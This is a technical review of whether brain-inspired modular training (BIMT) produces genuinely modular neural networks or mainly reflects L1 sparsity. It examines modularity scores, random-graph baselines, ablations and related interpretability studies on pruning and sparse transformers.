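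The best recent support for the sparsity reading comes from networks whose neurons have no positions. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks on several rules at once with an ordinary sparsity penalty. They found small sets of weights, each tied to one rule. When they silenced every weight outside a set, the network kept much of its performance on that rule but did worse on the others. These sets can overlap, especially in the early layers, so they are evidence of functional specialization but not of separate bundles in the wiring.

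In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) found evidence against two hypotheses. The first was that modularity only helps to visualize small networks and contributes little to the search for circuits, the small subnetworks behind particular behaviours. The second was that modular training makes good circuits harder to find. The search was faster in BIMT networks, but Nainani attributes much of the speedup to their sparsity, so the result does not by itself show that neuron positions and the penalty on connection length help.

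Neuron positions may affect what the network learns as well as how it looks when drawn. Liu and colleagues report that plain L1 left their toy regression network sparse but not modular. Liu also argues in the interview that swaps can improve the final prediction loss for some tasks, because shorter connections are penalized less.

The sparsity reading is weakest in cases like the two blocks and the ring, which plain L1 penalizes equally, so the reading depends on such ties being rare in practice. Ties are plausibly rare when a task has independent parts, because connections between the parts are unnecessary. This is less clear when the parts have to share information and the network can do this in several equally sparse ways.

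Plain L1 also cannot explain anatomical modularity, which Liu, Khona and colleagues suggest a connection cost can produce. But if the sparsity reading is right, training a network with plain L1 and reordering its neurons afterwards should reveal much the same modules as BIMT, provided the two networks are equally sparse and accurate.

### Tasks that already come in parts

Liu acknowledges in the interview that the team chose formulas with known modular properties, such as outputs that depend on separate sets of inputs. They wanted to see the network split into two independent parts, and they interleaved the inputs so that the swaps would have to sort them.

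Testing BIMT on a task with known structure is a good check, because the experimenters know what the right answer looks like. The result is not trivial either, since ordinary training can leave the network tangled on the same task. When nobody knows the task's structure, a split is harder to interpret, because experimenters need to know how often BIMT also splits networks trained on tasks without parts. Clune and colleagues give reason for caution, since their connection penalty raised the modularity score even on a task with no natural parts.

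The evidence for the sparsity reading is limited in a similar way. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they specified the boundaries between rules and gave each rule its own outputs. It is not known whether similar subnetworks would form if the tasks were implicit in the data.

The hidden-structure and task-choice readings both predict no meaningful division when a task has only one part. Liu says that separating two crescent-shaped groups of points is probably such a task, and is not confident that the digit classifier has meaningful modules. Soligo and colleagues found a single module in a network that plays Pong, which they attribute to the game's simple navigation. These cases fit both readings, which differ on whether BIMT can find parts that nobody knew were there.

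In modular addition, the network formed several parallel modules even though the experimenters had not divided the task into subtasks. This surprised them, and it counts against the idea that BIMT only returns divisions that the experimenters built in. Liu interprets the modules as imperfect solutions whose combined output corrects their individual errors. If so, the modules may be a feature of how a penalized network solves the task, and not of the task itself.

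### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Even if a network splits cleanly into modules, its neurons may be hard to interpret. Nainani worries that modular training could make a network so sparse that all its neurons become polysemantic, meaning that each responds to a mixture of unrelated inputs. The worry comes from research on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting features share neurons. For example, if a layer has to represent four features but only two of its neurons remain active, each neuron may have to respond to several features. The graph would look simple, but a researcher could not give each neuron a single meaning. Nainani calls this the biggest threat to interpretability but does not test it.

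Neuron sharing is probably a greater danger within modules than between them. BIMT penalizes weights and biases, but not the number of active neurons, so sharing a neuron lowers the penalty only if it saves enough connection weight. A neuron that serves two distant modules needs a long connection to at least one of them, which BIMT discourages. Connections within a module are short, so BIMT discourages sharing there much less. A module could therefore have a clear function even if its individual neurons do not.

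### Where the readings part

| Question | Observation that would favour one side |
|---|---|
| Does a high modularity score show that a network has modules? | If BIMT raises the score just as much on tasks without separate parts, a high score is poor evidence of hidden structure. |
| Does connection length add anything beyond sparsity? | If equally sparse and accurate L1 networks show the same modules after reordering, this favours the sparsity reading. |
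| Do modules appear only where the experimenters expected them? | If BIMT reveals an unknown division that researchers then confirm by other means, this favours the hidden-structure reading. |
| Do the modules match circuits that researchers already know? | If the same known circuit appears from most seeds, this favours the hidden-structure reading. If BIMT leads to a different solution, the penalty has probably helped to shape it. |
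| Does each module do its own job? | If disabling a module impairs one identifiable behaviour, the wiring reflects function. If it impairs a mixture of unrelated behaviours, the clean picture is misleading. |
| Does a length penalty bring function and location together? | If neurons with the same function are just as close together in a reordered L1 network, this favours the sparsity reading. |
| Do modules persist in larger networks and on less tidy tasks? | If similar modules recur across seeds on images or language, this counts against the task-choice reading. |
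| Can researchers remove one module and spare the rest? | If one ability disappears and the others survive, the modules are separate in function. If every ability suffers, they depend on each other, however separate they look. |

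## Whether a high modularity score shows that modules exist

The main quantitative evidence that BIMT makes networks modular is a table of modularity scores that Liu and colleagues added at a reviewer's request. BIMT scores highest on all eight tasks, but how strongly this supports the claim depends on what else can raise the score.

### How the score works

Newman's modularity, Q, scores a particular division of the neurons into groups. It takes the share of connections that fall inside the groups and subtracts the share that chance would put there if every neuron kept its number of connections but had random partners:

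Q = sum over all groups of [L/m − (k/2m)²].

Here m is the number of connections in the network, L is the number inside the group, and k is the number of connection ends in the group. Every connection has two ends, so the whole network has 2m ends. The weighted version replaces these counts with sums of absolute weights, so it includes weak connections that would be too faint to see in a drawing, in proportion to their weight. A network's modularity is the highest Q of any division of the network into groups.

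The two blocks and the ring from the worked example make good test cases. Both have 8 connections and therefore 16 ends. Each block contains 4 connections and 8 ends, so the natural division gives

Q = 2 × [4/8 − (8/16)²] = 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.50.

The best division of the ring cuts it into arcs of 3, 3 and 2 neurons, which keeps 5 connections inside the groups:

Q = 5/8 − (6² + 6² + 4²)/16² = 0.625 − 0.344 = 0.28.

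The connected strip with the same length penalty as the blocks scores 0.37. Q therefore gives a sensible ranking of these small networks, which all have the same number of neurons and the same number of connections.

But the ranking breaks down when the networks differ in size. Consider a single unbroken chain of 17 neurons and 16 connections. It has no separate parts, since every neuron links to the next. Three cuts divide it into pieces of 5, 4, 4 and 4 neurons, and 13 of the 16 connections stay inside the pieces. The pieces have 9, 8, 8 and 7 connection ends, so

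Q = 13/16 − (9² + 8² + 8² + 7²)/32² = 0.8125 − 0.252 = 0.56.

The chain scores higher than the two blocks, although no connections link the blocks, because the subtracted term shrinks as the number of groups grows. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, explain that a division into k groups can never score more than 1 − 1/k. Two groups can therefore score at most 0.50, even with no connections between them, while a long chain can be divided into many groups by cutting only one connection at each boundary.

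BIMT networks average 0.581 on a symbolic formula with two independent parts, which is above the ceiling for two groups. In at least some runs, the division being scored must therefore have had three or more groups, so the score measured something other than the split between the two parts.

Liu and colleagues told the reviewer that they had used the *modularity* function in NetworkX, a Python package for analysing graphs, but they did not say how they chose the groups. According to its documentation, the function scores whatever division the user supplies, so a separate step must have produced the division. The reviewer had also asked how many modules each network had, but the table does not include that number.

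Even the best-scoring division does not reliably identify modules. McDiarmid and Skerman describe a general result that this division never splits a separate component with fewer than √(2m) connections, where m is the number of connections in the whole network. In a network with 200 connections, it never splits a separate component with fewer than 20, even if that component consists of two dense blocks joined by one connection. Soligo and colleagues report that the Louvain algorithm, a common method of searching for a division with a high Q, has limitations on neural networks because they differ from the networks that researchers usually study with it.

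### BIMT's scores and the share that L1 achieves alone

Liu and colleagues trained networks with no penalty, with plain L1 and with BIMT, using five random seeds for each. The last column below gives the rise from no penalty to L1 as a share of the rise from no penalty to BIMT.

| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | Share of the rise from L1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (a): two independent outputs | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 | 82% |
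| Formula (b): outputs that share features | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 | 78% |
| Formula (c): one output built from an intermediate quantity | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 | 74% |
| Two moons | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 | none |
| Addition modulo 59 | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 | 71% |
| Permutations of four objects | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 | 48% |
| Regression with a small transformer | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 | none |
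| Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 | 16% |

On formula (a), for instance, L1 raises the score by 0.305 and BIMT raises it by 0.374, so L1 achieves 82% of BIMT's increase. The shares are rough because the runs vary. On this formula, the two methods differ by 0.069, and each has a standard deviation of 0.042 across seeds. Still, BIMT leads on every task, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

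On four tasks, L1 produces at least 70% of the rise in Q without using neuron positions. This seems to strongly support the sparsity reading, but it raises a problem for both sides. If Q measures modules, plain L1 produces most of them on these tasks. If L1 networks can score 0.4 or 0.5 without real modules, then Q does not measure modules, and BIMT's higher score is weak evidence that it has produced any. Liu and colleagues describe the L1 network in their toy regression problem as sparse but not modular, which fits poorly with how much L1 raises Q on other tasks.

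The low shares are also hard to interpret. On permutations, about half of the rise depends on something that BIMT adds to L1, which is the table's best support for the idea that connection length matters. But L1 also contributes little or nothing on two moons and handwritten digits, where Liu doubts that there are meaningful modules to find. BIMT may raise the score on such tasks only because it penalizes long connections.

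The size of the increases gives some support to the hidden-structure reading. BIMT raises Q by 0.25 to 0.51 on the formulas and the two algebraic tasks but by only 0.05 on two moons, which is roughly what one would expect if Q tracked the structure of the task. However, the networks also differ in size, and the table does not show how many weights survive in each. BIMT's networks may also be sparser, because its average penalty is stronger than that of L1 at the same λ if y* is the same. Sparsity has a large effect on Q even in graphs with no structure.

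### Random graphs score highly when they are sparse

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed that a random graph can have a modularity well above zero. Such a graph has slightly denser patches by chance, and there are so many ways to divide its nodes that some division will group the nodes in those patches together.

Their example has 200 nodes and about 400 connections between random pairs. A random division into seven groups would put about 8 connections inside each group. The best division typically puts about 36 inside each, or 252 in total, which gives a Q of 252/400 − 1/7, or about 0.49. They point out that a random graph can score as highly as one deliberately built from modules.

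For a random graph with S nodes and an average of d connections per node, they propose the approximation

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/d)^(2/3),

which agreed well with their simulations for graphs that were sparse but still connected. To get a feel for it, imagine that a trained network has 40 active neurons. A random graph of that size would score about 0.23 with 200 connections, 0.37 with 100, 0.52 with 60 and 0.68 with 40. Removing connections at random would therefore raise Q steadily without creating any parts that correspond to the task. The BIMT scores on the formulas and algebraic tasks, from 0.39 to 0.63, all lie within this range.

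These figures are only a guide, because the formula describes graphs in which any two nodes can connect, whereas a multilayer perceptron only has connections between adjacent layers. The formula's exponent is also wrong for dense graphs, where McDiarmid and Skerman proved that Q falls in proportion to 1/√d, more slowly than Guimerà and colleagues predicted. *New bounds on the modularity of G(n, p)* (Rybarczyk and Sulkowska, 2025) narrowed the range of Q for large random graphs with a large d to between about 0.76/√d and 2.91/√d. McDiarmid and Skerman also report that Q approaches 1 in large random graphs whose nodes have at most about one connection on average. This happens because such graphs break into many small fragments, each of which makes a very good group.

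So the theory clearly predicts that removing most of a network's connections with a penalty will tend to raise its modularity, whatever the task.

### Trees and strips

Liu and colleagues describe the network that learned modular addition as a tree with three roots, and trees can have a very high modularity score (Q). Guimerà and colleagues estimate that a tree with S nodes has a Q of 1 − 2/√S, the same as a ring. That gives 0.60 for 25 nodes and 0.80 for 100.

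Bagrow (2012), in *Communities and bottlenecks*, calculated the modularity score Q for a regular tree, whose root has z + 1 branches and whose later nodes each have z until the tree stops. Treating each main branch as a group cuts only z + 1 connections, and Q approaches z/(z + 1) as the tree grows deeper. With z = 3 and only three generations, Q is about 0.69. Bagrow also generated random trees whose nodes had four children on average. In trees with six generations, the Louvain algorithm found divisions that scored 0.98.

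None of these groups is densely connected inside. A tree has the fewest connections that can link all its nodes, so Bagrow concludes that bottlenecks, places where very few connections join one region to another, are enough for a high Q. Sparse training produces many bottlenecks.

Not every tree scores highly, though. If one hidden neuron connects to all the others and they have no further connections, the best Q is 0. McDiarmid and Skerman's survey gives this result more generally, for any graph whose nodes fall into two sets with every possible connection between the sets and none within them. A BIMT network in which a few neurons collect signals from many others could therefore score well below the estimate for trees.

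A tree with a high modularity score sometimes does contain modules. If three branches meet only at the output, each branch is a module in a useful sense. But a chain can have the same score, even though its pieces are only successive steps of one calculation.

Short connections cause a similar problem. Suppose 100 nodes lie in a row and each connects to its two nearest neighbours on either side. The connections follow the same pattern along the whole row, so there is no natural boundary. The formula that Guimerà and colleagues give for such a lattice gives a modularity of 1 − √(6/100), or about 0.76. By their approximation, a random graph with as many nodes and connections scores 0.50. A penalty on length can therefore raise Q well above the random level by making the wiring local, even if the network does not divide into separate parts.

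Experiments with spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, fit this explanation. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to recognise spoken digits and varied the strength of the penalty, using 20 seeds. Q kept rising as they strengthened a penalty proportional to distance. With plain L1, Q peaked, so strengthening L1 did not close the gap between the two penalties.

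Mészáros and colleagues also measured clustering, which is high when a neuron's neighbours tend to connect to each other, and compared it with the value for shuffled weights. Plain L1 scored higher than the distance penalty on this measure, the reverse of their order on modularity. The two results do not conflict, because clustering and modularity are different properties. But they used the shuffled baseline only for clustering, so it is unclear how much of the rise in Q would also appear in a shuffled network.

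### Depth can raise the score too

A layered network can have a positive Q simply because it is deep. If a fully connected network has equal weights and one hidden layer, Q is 0. If it has two hidden layers and the same number of neurons in every layer, the first two layers can form one group and the last two another. Two of the three sets of weights then lie inside the groups, and each group has half of the connection ends, so Q is 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17.

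On modular addition, a network that also had two hidden layers scored 0.194 after ordinary training. Its layers may not be equally wide or have equal total weight, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence. Still, the similarity suggests that some of the score in the "no penalty" column comes from the order of the layers.

Weighted Q also depends on how a network distributes its weights between layers. In the same equal-weight network, with ReLU activations and no biases, multiplying the first set of weights by 10, dividing the second by 100 and multiplying the third by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But Q rises from 0.17 to 0.50, the same as for two separate blocks, because nearly all the connection weight now lies inside the two groups. An L1 penalty discourages such lopsided weights, so this extreme case would not arise under BIMT. Smaller differences between layers could still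 shift the scores, even though they are not evidence of parallel modules.

### The comparison that is missing

Guimerà and colleagues argue that researchers must compare a network's modularity with that of a random graph. For BIMT, the right comparison is with random layered networks that have the same number of surviving weights. Liu and colleagues report no such baseline.

The network's score must be compared with the scores of networks whose connections are random, with a new search for the best groups in each one. Comparing the chosen division with random divisions of the same network is too weak a test. McDiarmid and Skerman note that a random division scores below zero on average, so almost any sensible division would pass.

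Filan, Casper and colleagues had already made this kind of comparison for ordinary networks in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), which Liu and colleagues cite. Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, which preserves the sparsity and the distribution of weights but destroys the pattern of connections. They used the normalized cut instead of Q. The normalized cut is the sum, over all groups, of the share of each group's connection weight that leads outside the group, so a lower value means a clearer division.

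They trained networks with four hidden layers on images of digits and clothing. Before pruning, L1 made the networks easier to divide in absolute terms, but less so relative to their own shuffled versions. They concluded that L1 and L2 penalties have irregular effects and sometimes produce "spuriously clusterable networks". This is a direct reason to be cautious about the L1 column in BIMT's table, and perhaps the BIMT column too.

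Their experiment with a penalty designed to encourage clusters is an even closer parallel. The penalty lowered the normalized cut of small digit classifiers from 10.02 to 8.93, but the same networks averaged 8.14 after shuffling, so they were easier to divide with their weights in random places. With pruning, the penalized networks scored 5.51 against 6.31 for their shuffles, and seven out of ten scored lower than all 50 shuffles, compared with four out of ten without the penalty. A penalty can therefore create real clusters, but the raw score could not distinguish this case from the earlier one.

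The shuffled comparison was also better at detecting tasks with separate parts. Filan and colleagues placed two small images side by side. In one version, both images showed the same class, and the network had to identify it. In the other, the classes were random, and the network had to add their numbers modulo 10, a task for which it is useful to process each half separately. The multilayer perceptrons trained on the second version were easier to divide relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms. If Q behaves the same way, the unadjusted scores in BIMT's table lack the comparison with shuffled networks that would provide information about the task.

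For BIMT, the test could go as follows:

1. Prune the smallest weights of a trained network and check that it still performs well.
2. Move the remaining weights in each layer to random places, using only the neurons that still have connections.
3. Search for the best division of the shuffled network and calculate its Q.
4. Repeat this many times, and do the same for an L1 network with as many surviving weights.

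The restriction in the second step matters because BIMT leaves many neurons idle. Spreading the weights over all neurons, including the idle ones, would break the random networks into fragments, which would raise their scores and make the test unfairly hard.

If Q exceeds its shuffled baseline by no more in BIMT networks than in L1 networks, BIMT's higher Q is probably a result of sparsity. A larger difference could still come from short connections spread evenly along the layers without forming modules, since a network like that also has a higher Q than a random graph. Ruling this out requires a second baseline that moves each connection to a random place along the layer but keeps its sideways length. Real modules would leave gaps that no connection crosses, and this baseline would fill them.

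The conclusion can depend on the choice of baseline, as Bagrow's results show. Bagrow tested whether even the worst-connected member of a group has more links within the group than chance would explain. The Louvain algorithm found groups in the random trees, and about 97% of them passed. In a nearly tree-like network of 133,319 mathematicians and their students, Q was 0.95 but only 2.4% of the groups passed. Bagrow cautions that neither passing nor failing establishes whether a group is meaningful.

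Both baselines for BIMT would take little work. Liu and colleagues have published their code, their experiments usually run within minutes on a laptop processor, and shuffling a network requires no further training.

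## Whether connection length adds anything beyond L1 sparsity and pruning

On four of the eight tasks, plain L1 produces at least 70% of BIMT's rise in the modularity score, but the score is so easy to raise that it doesn't show what the length penalty contributes. Liu and colleagues tested this more directly with an ablation on a small regression problem, removing BIMT's ingredients one at a time and examining the resulting networks.

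### The five-way ablation

The network receives four numbers and has to output y₁ = x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and y₂ = x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. Liu and colleagues gave it two hidden layers and trained it in five ways: with no penalty, with plain L1, with L1 weighted by connection length, with plain L1 and swaps, and with full BIMT.

The network can keep two parts separate until the last layer, where they must join because each output depends on all four inputs. The outputs are x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃, so one part can compute x₁x₄ from x₁ and x₄ alone while the other computes x₂x₃, and the last layer only has to add and subtract. If the products are 0.4 and −0.2, for example, the outputs are 0.2 and 0.6.

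Size alone is a reason to prefer this solution. If each hidden neuron squares its total input, two neurons are enough for each product, because x₁x₄ = [(x₁ + x₄)² − (x₁ − x₄)²]/4. Four are therefore enough for both outputs, and no network of this kind can use fewer. Any network that uses four must divide them between the products. Its four totals must be independent of each other, so a combination of their squares can equal x₁x₄ only if it uses exactly two of them, and those two can involve only x₁ and x₄. Real SiLU neurons only approximate squares, and L1 penalizes weights rather than neurons, so this does not prove that L1 training will find the split. It does suggest that the split network is the smallest solution even without a penalty on connection length.

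Liu and colleagues judged the networks mainly by eye. Full BIMT produced the simplest network, with two clearly parallel modules. Using only the length weighting or only the swaps gave reasonably interpretable networks, while plain L1 gave a reasonably sparse network that was not modular. Test loss with BIMT was higher than with no penalty but lower than with plain L1.

The network trained with plain L1 and swaps is very close to the control needed to test the sparsity explanation. Reordering the neurons changes neither the prediction loss nor the plain L1 penalty, so swaps should not change what gradient descent learns, though they might disturb it if the running averages that Adam keeps for each weight do not move with the neurons. Apart from chance, this network should be a plain L1 network with its neurons in a tidier order. If it looks reasonably interpretable and the plain L1 network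 does not, much of the difference comes from how the neurons are arranged in the drawing.

The length weighting does change what the network learns, and an appendix to the preprint suggests that the change is useful. Liu and colleagues set all weights and biases with magnitudes below a threshold to zero in each trained network, and measured the test loss as they raised the threshold. Length-weighted L1 and full BIMT gave the best curves of loss against the number of remaining parameters, ahead of plain L1. On this task, the gain therefore came from the length weighting, and the swaps brought no clear benefit for pruning. The game-playing agents of Soligo and colleagues, however, needed the swaps to make up for lost sparsity.

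### The cost in accuracy

The preprint compares accuracy only with and without BIMT. In the published version, Liu and colleagues add plain L1 and average over five seeds.

| Task | Measure | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (a) | loss | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 |
| Formula (b) | loss | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 |
| Formula (c) | loss | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 |
| Regression with a small transformer | loss | 0.000078 | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
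| Two moons | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Permutations of four objects | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | accuracy | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

BIMT and L1 have about the same loss on formula (a), where the difference of 0.0005 is smaller than either method's standard deviation across seeds. BIMT's loss is about seven times that of L1 on formulas (b) and (c), and 2.5 times as high on the transformer task. These are still good fits. Formula (c) is the distance between the points (x₁, x₃) and (x₂, x₄), which has a variance of about 0.25 over the random inputs, so BIMT leaves about 0.5% of the variance unexplained and L1 about 0.07%. On the classification tasks, BIMT performs as well as L1 or negligibly worse.

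This makes the modularity scores harder to compare. On formula (c), BIMT has a higher Q than L1 but also a much larger error. A stronger L1 penalty would probably have removed more weights and raised both the error and Q. A fair comparison would use an L1 network whose loss is also 0.0013, which the table does not include.

### Equal λ is not equal pressure

With the same λ and y*, BIMT applies a stronger average penalty than plain L1, as the example with four neurons in each layer showed. In a wide layer, two positions picked at random are on average a third of the width apart. If the width A is 2 and y* is 0.1, the average connection length at the start of training is 2/3 + 0.1, or about 0.77. BIMT's average penalty per unit of weight is then almost eight times that of plain L1. With y* = 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3.

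The gap in penalty strength narrows as the wiring gets shorter, but every weight in the BIMT network still faces a penalty at least as strong as in the L1 network, because no connection is shorter than y*. From these settings alone, one would expect BIMT to produce sparser networks and higher losses, and quite possibly better pruning curves and higher modularity scores, even if distance itself contributed nothing.

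It is not clear that the baseline used these settings. The main text gives values of λ for BIMT but not for L1, and does not mention rescaling. It describes setting A = 0 as the way to turn off the preference for short connections, which would leave a penalty of 0.1λ per unit of weight in the symbolic tasks. But in Liu's essay on structure regression, the L1 penalty is λ|w| and BIMT's is that amount multiplied by connection length. Taken literally, this would make plain L1 the stronger penalty, at λ per unit of weight against an average of 0.77λ for BIMT. The code repository, KindXiaoming's *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)*, lists notebooks for the symbolic formulas and the five other main experiments but none for the five-way ablation.

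On formula (b) and the transformer task, L1 has almost the same loss as no penalty, which suggests that it constrained the network only slightly. L1 also left the modularity score Q unchanged on the transformer task, but this may only mean that the penalty was too weak to have much effect. In the five-way ablation, plain L1 had a higher loss than BIMT. This would count in favour of the length weighting if L1's penalty was the weaker of the two, but if it was the stronger, a higher loss is to be expected.

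### Circuits in digit classifiers

Nainani's study of circuit discovery is the most detailed independent comparison of the same five training methods. Nainani trained one multilayer perceptron with each method to classify handwritten digits, using the default settings in Liu and colleagues' code. Nainani aimed to find a circuit for a particular skill in each network and compare the circuits.

The search used activation patching, which identifies the neurons responsible for a difference between two inputs. To look for neurons that detect circles, for example, one can run the network on an 8 and a 3 and record every activation, then run the 3 again with one neuron's activation replaced by its value for the 8. If the network's ten output scores, or logits, move close to those for the 8, the neuron matters for whatever distinguishes the two digits. Nainani tested each neuron this way and formed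 the circuit from those in each layer that brought the scores closest.

The digit pairs for circles were 3 with 8 and 5 with 6. The pairs for straight lines were 1 with 3, 4 with 9, and 7 with 9. These labels slightly overstate how well the pairs isolate each shape, since neurons that separate a 3 from an 8 don't necessarily respond to circles in general, and many people write a 9 with a straight stroke.

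In the table below, the logit difference is the gap between the whole network's scores and those of the circuit alone, so lower is better. A sparsity of 1 would mean the circuit had no connections left.

| Training | Logit difference, circles | Logit difference, lines | Sparsity, circles / lines | Search time in seconds, circles / lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 0.864 / 0.864 | 95.4 / 86.5 |
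| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 0.955 / 0.956 | 94.3 / 86.1 |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 0.963 / 0.958 | 94.8 / 86.9 |
| Length-weighted L1 | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 0.982 / 0.981 | 94.3 / 86.5 |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 0.986 / 0.984 | 93.8 / 84.5 |

BIMT has the best figure in every column, and Nainani concludes that it makes circuit discovery better and faster. But most of the improvement comes from L1. L1 alone achieves 86% of BIMT's reduction in logit difference on circles and 99% on lines. The remaining gap is substantial for circles (2.34 for L1 against 1.27 for BIMT), while for lines the two figures are well within each other's margins. Even on circles, the practical difference is small. BIMT's circuit correctly told a 3 from an 8 97.0% of the time, and L1's did so 96.1% of the time.

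The margins also don't measure how much the result would change if the networks were trained with another random seed, which is an important source of variation. Nainani calculated them from 50 samples of 500 images each, with only one trained network for each method, so they measure only how much the result depends on the choice of images.

The two networks trained with plain L1, one with swaps and one without, give a rough idea of how much results vary between seeds. As in the five-way ablation, swaps should not change what such a network learns, so any difference comes mostly from chance or from swaps disturbing the optimizer. The network with swaps does better by 0.39 on circles and worse by 0.31 on lines. BIMT's advantage over plain L1 on lines, 0.05, is far smaller than these differences. Its advantage on circles, 1.07, is well above them, but a single pair of networks gives a poor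 estimate of seed variation.

Logit difference also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all of a network's logits would double its logit difference without changing its predictions. Penalties on weights tend to shrink the logits, so part of the large gap between the unpenalized network and the others may come from scale rather than the quality of their circuits.

BIMT's gains in search speed are too small to mean much. Its search was 0.6% faster than L1's on circles and 1.8% faster on lines. Nainani also timed the networks on 500,000 images, and BIMT took 65.8 seconds while L1 took 64.7, a difference of 1.7%. Since neither the penalty nor the swaps add any calculations to a trained network, this difference is most likely timing noise, and it is about as large as the differences in search time. During training, the swaps raised memory use to almost 1.5 times that of the other methods.

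BIMT's clearest advantage is in sparsity. Its circuits keep about 1.5% of the connections, compared with about 4.5% for plain L1. Length-weighted L1 without swaps keeps 1.8%, so the length weighting accounts for most of the gap. But one would also expect a stronger average penalty to make circuits sparser, and Nainani did not adjust λ to give the networks equal sparsity or accuracy.

### Pruning that uncovers known parts

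If sparsity is the main cause of modularity, methods that ignore distance should also be able to find the parts of a task. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, tested this with pruning. They first trained networks on a logical function with four inputs and four outputs, in which two outputs depended only on the first two inputs and the other two only on the last two. For each pair of input and output, they multiplied the absolute values of the weights along each connecting path and summed the products. After ordinary training, in networks with two or three hidden layers, the paths within each half of the function were not significantly stronger than the paths between the halves. After pruning, the halves were clearly separate.

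The pruning procedure removes a fixed share of the smallest weights, retrains the network and repeats these steps until the network can no longer match its original accuracy. It then returns to the last version that did and continues in steps half as large. The sparsity therefore adapts to the task, and no one has to choose a penalty strength.

Pruning weights alone left extra neurons when several outputs had to share an intermediate result. In one task, four inputs fed three logical gates, which fed two more, and sixteen outputs used those two. Weight pruning usually reduced the second hidden layer to the two neurons it needed, but the first layer kept more than the three it needed. Patil and colleagues solved this by pruning whole neurons first. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the sensitivity of the loss to that activation, removed the neurons with the smallest products, and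 pruned individual weights only once they could remove no more neurons.

In a larger test, the network received two handwritten digits side by side and had to identify both. Patil and colleagues trained networks of three widths and three depths, with four seeds each. In 33 of the 36 trials, pruning left two completely separate modules, and accuracy stayed at 99% or above. These trials are stronger evidence for separation than a picture of one well-chosen network, and they used no neuron positions. But the task is about as separable as a task can be, so they show only that a length penalty is unnecessary in the easiest case.

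The more inputs two subtasks shared, the less often the method recovered them. On a task that fed two digits into three logical functions, it usually found the three output modules, but it found the two input modules only in deeper networks and tended to group the neurons in the middle layers together. Networks with too few layers also merged steps that deeper ones kept separate. A length penalty might help in such cases, but Patil and colleagues did not compare their method with BIMT, so there is no evidence that BIMT would have done better.

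### Sparse circuits in language models

Much larger networks also become easier to read when they are sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer weights. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. They also limited the number of active neurons, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of sparse weights.

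Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation so that it couldn't respond to the input. The circuits in sparse models had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data. Disabling a task's circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact sharply reduced performance on that task.

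The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it needs only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to where the string must end. For a task with nested lists, the circuit averages the number of opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake, and the whole model did make that mistake.

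This is good evidence that sparsity can produce understandable circuits without any notion of distance, but weaker evidence that it produces modules. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine, and the six channels in the bracket circuit have 283. A researcher can trace these circuits, but they are not as separate from the rest of the network as BIMT's bundles seem to be. A length penalty might therefore still help to separate circuits that sparsity has already made small.

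A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights. A substantial fraction of the weights that remained in the sparse transformers could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

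### Modules from noise

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, obtained modules by adding random noise to the activation of every hidden neuron during training, and their results count partly against plain L1. Their networks had to apply a different, unrelated function to each of four inputs. The networks mixed the four signals when the noise had a constant size, but developed four separate modules when the noise grew with the neuron's activation.

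This is because a mixed network lets irrelevant inputs affect its hidden neurons and relies on these effects cancelling out later to get the right answer. Noise disrupts the cancellation, so mixing increases the error. For noise of constant size, however, the expected extra error is an ordinary L2 penalty, which does not favour separate signals over mixed ones.

Qian and colleagues then replaced the noise with a penalty that has a similar effect. The penalty is the sum, over all connections, of the squared weight times the square of the activation that the connection carries. Like BIMT's penalty, it penalizes equal weights by different amounts, but the amount depends on how strongly each neuron fires and not on where it sits. It produced four modules in networks whose activation function keeps rising for large inputs, as ReLU does. The separation was weaker with functions that level off.

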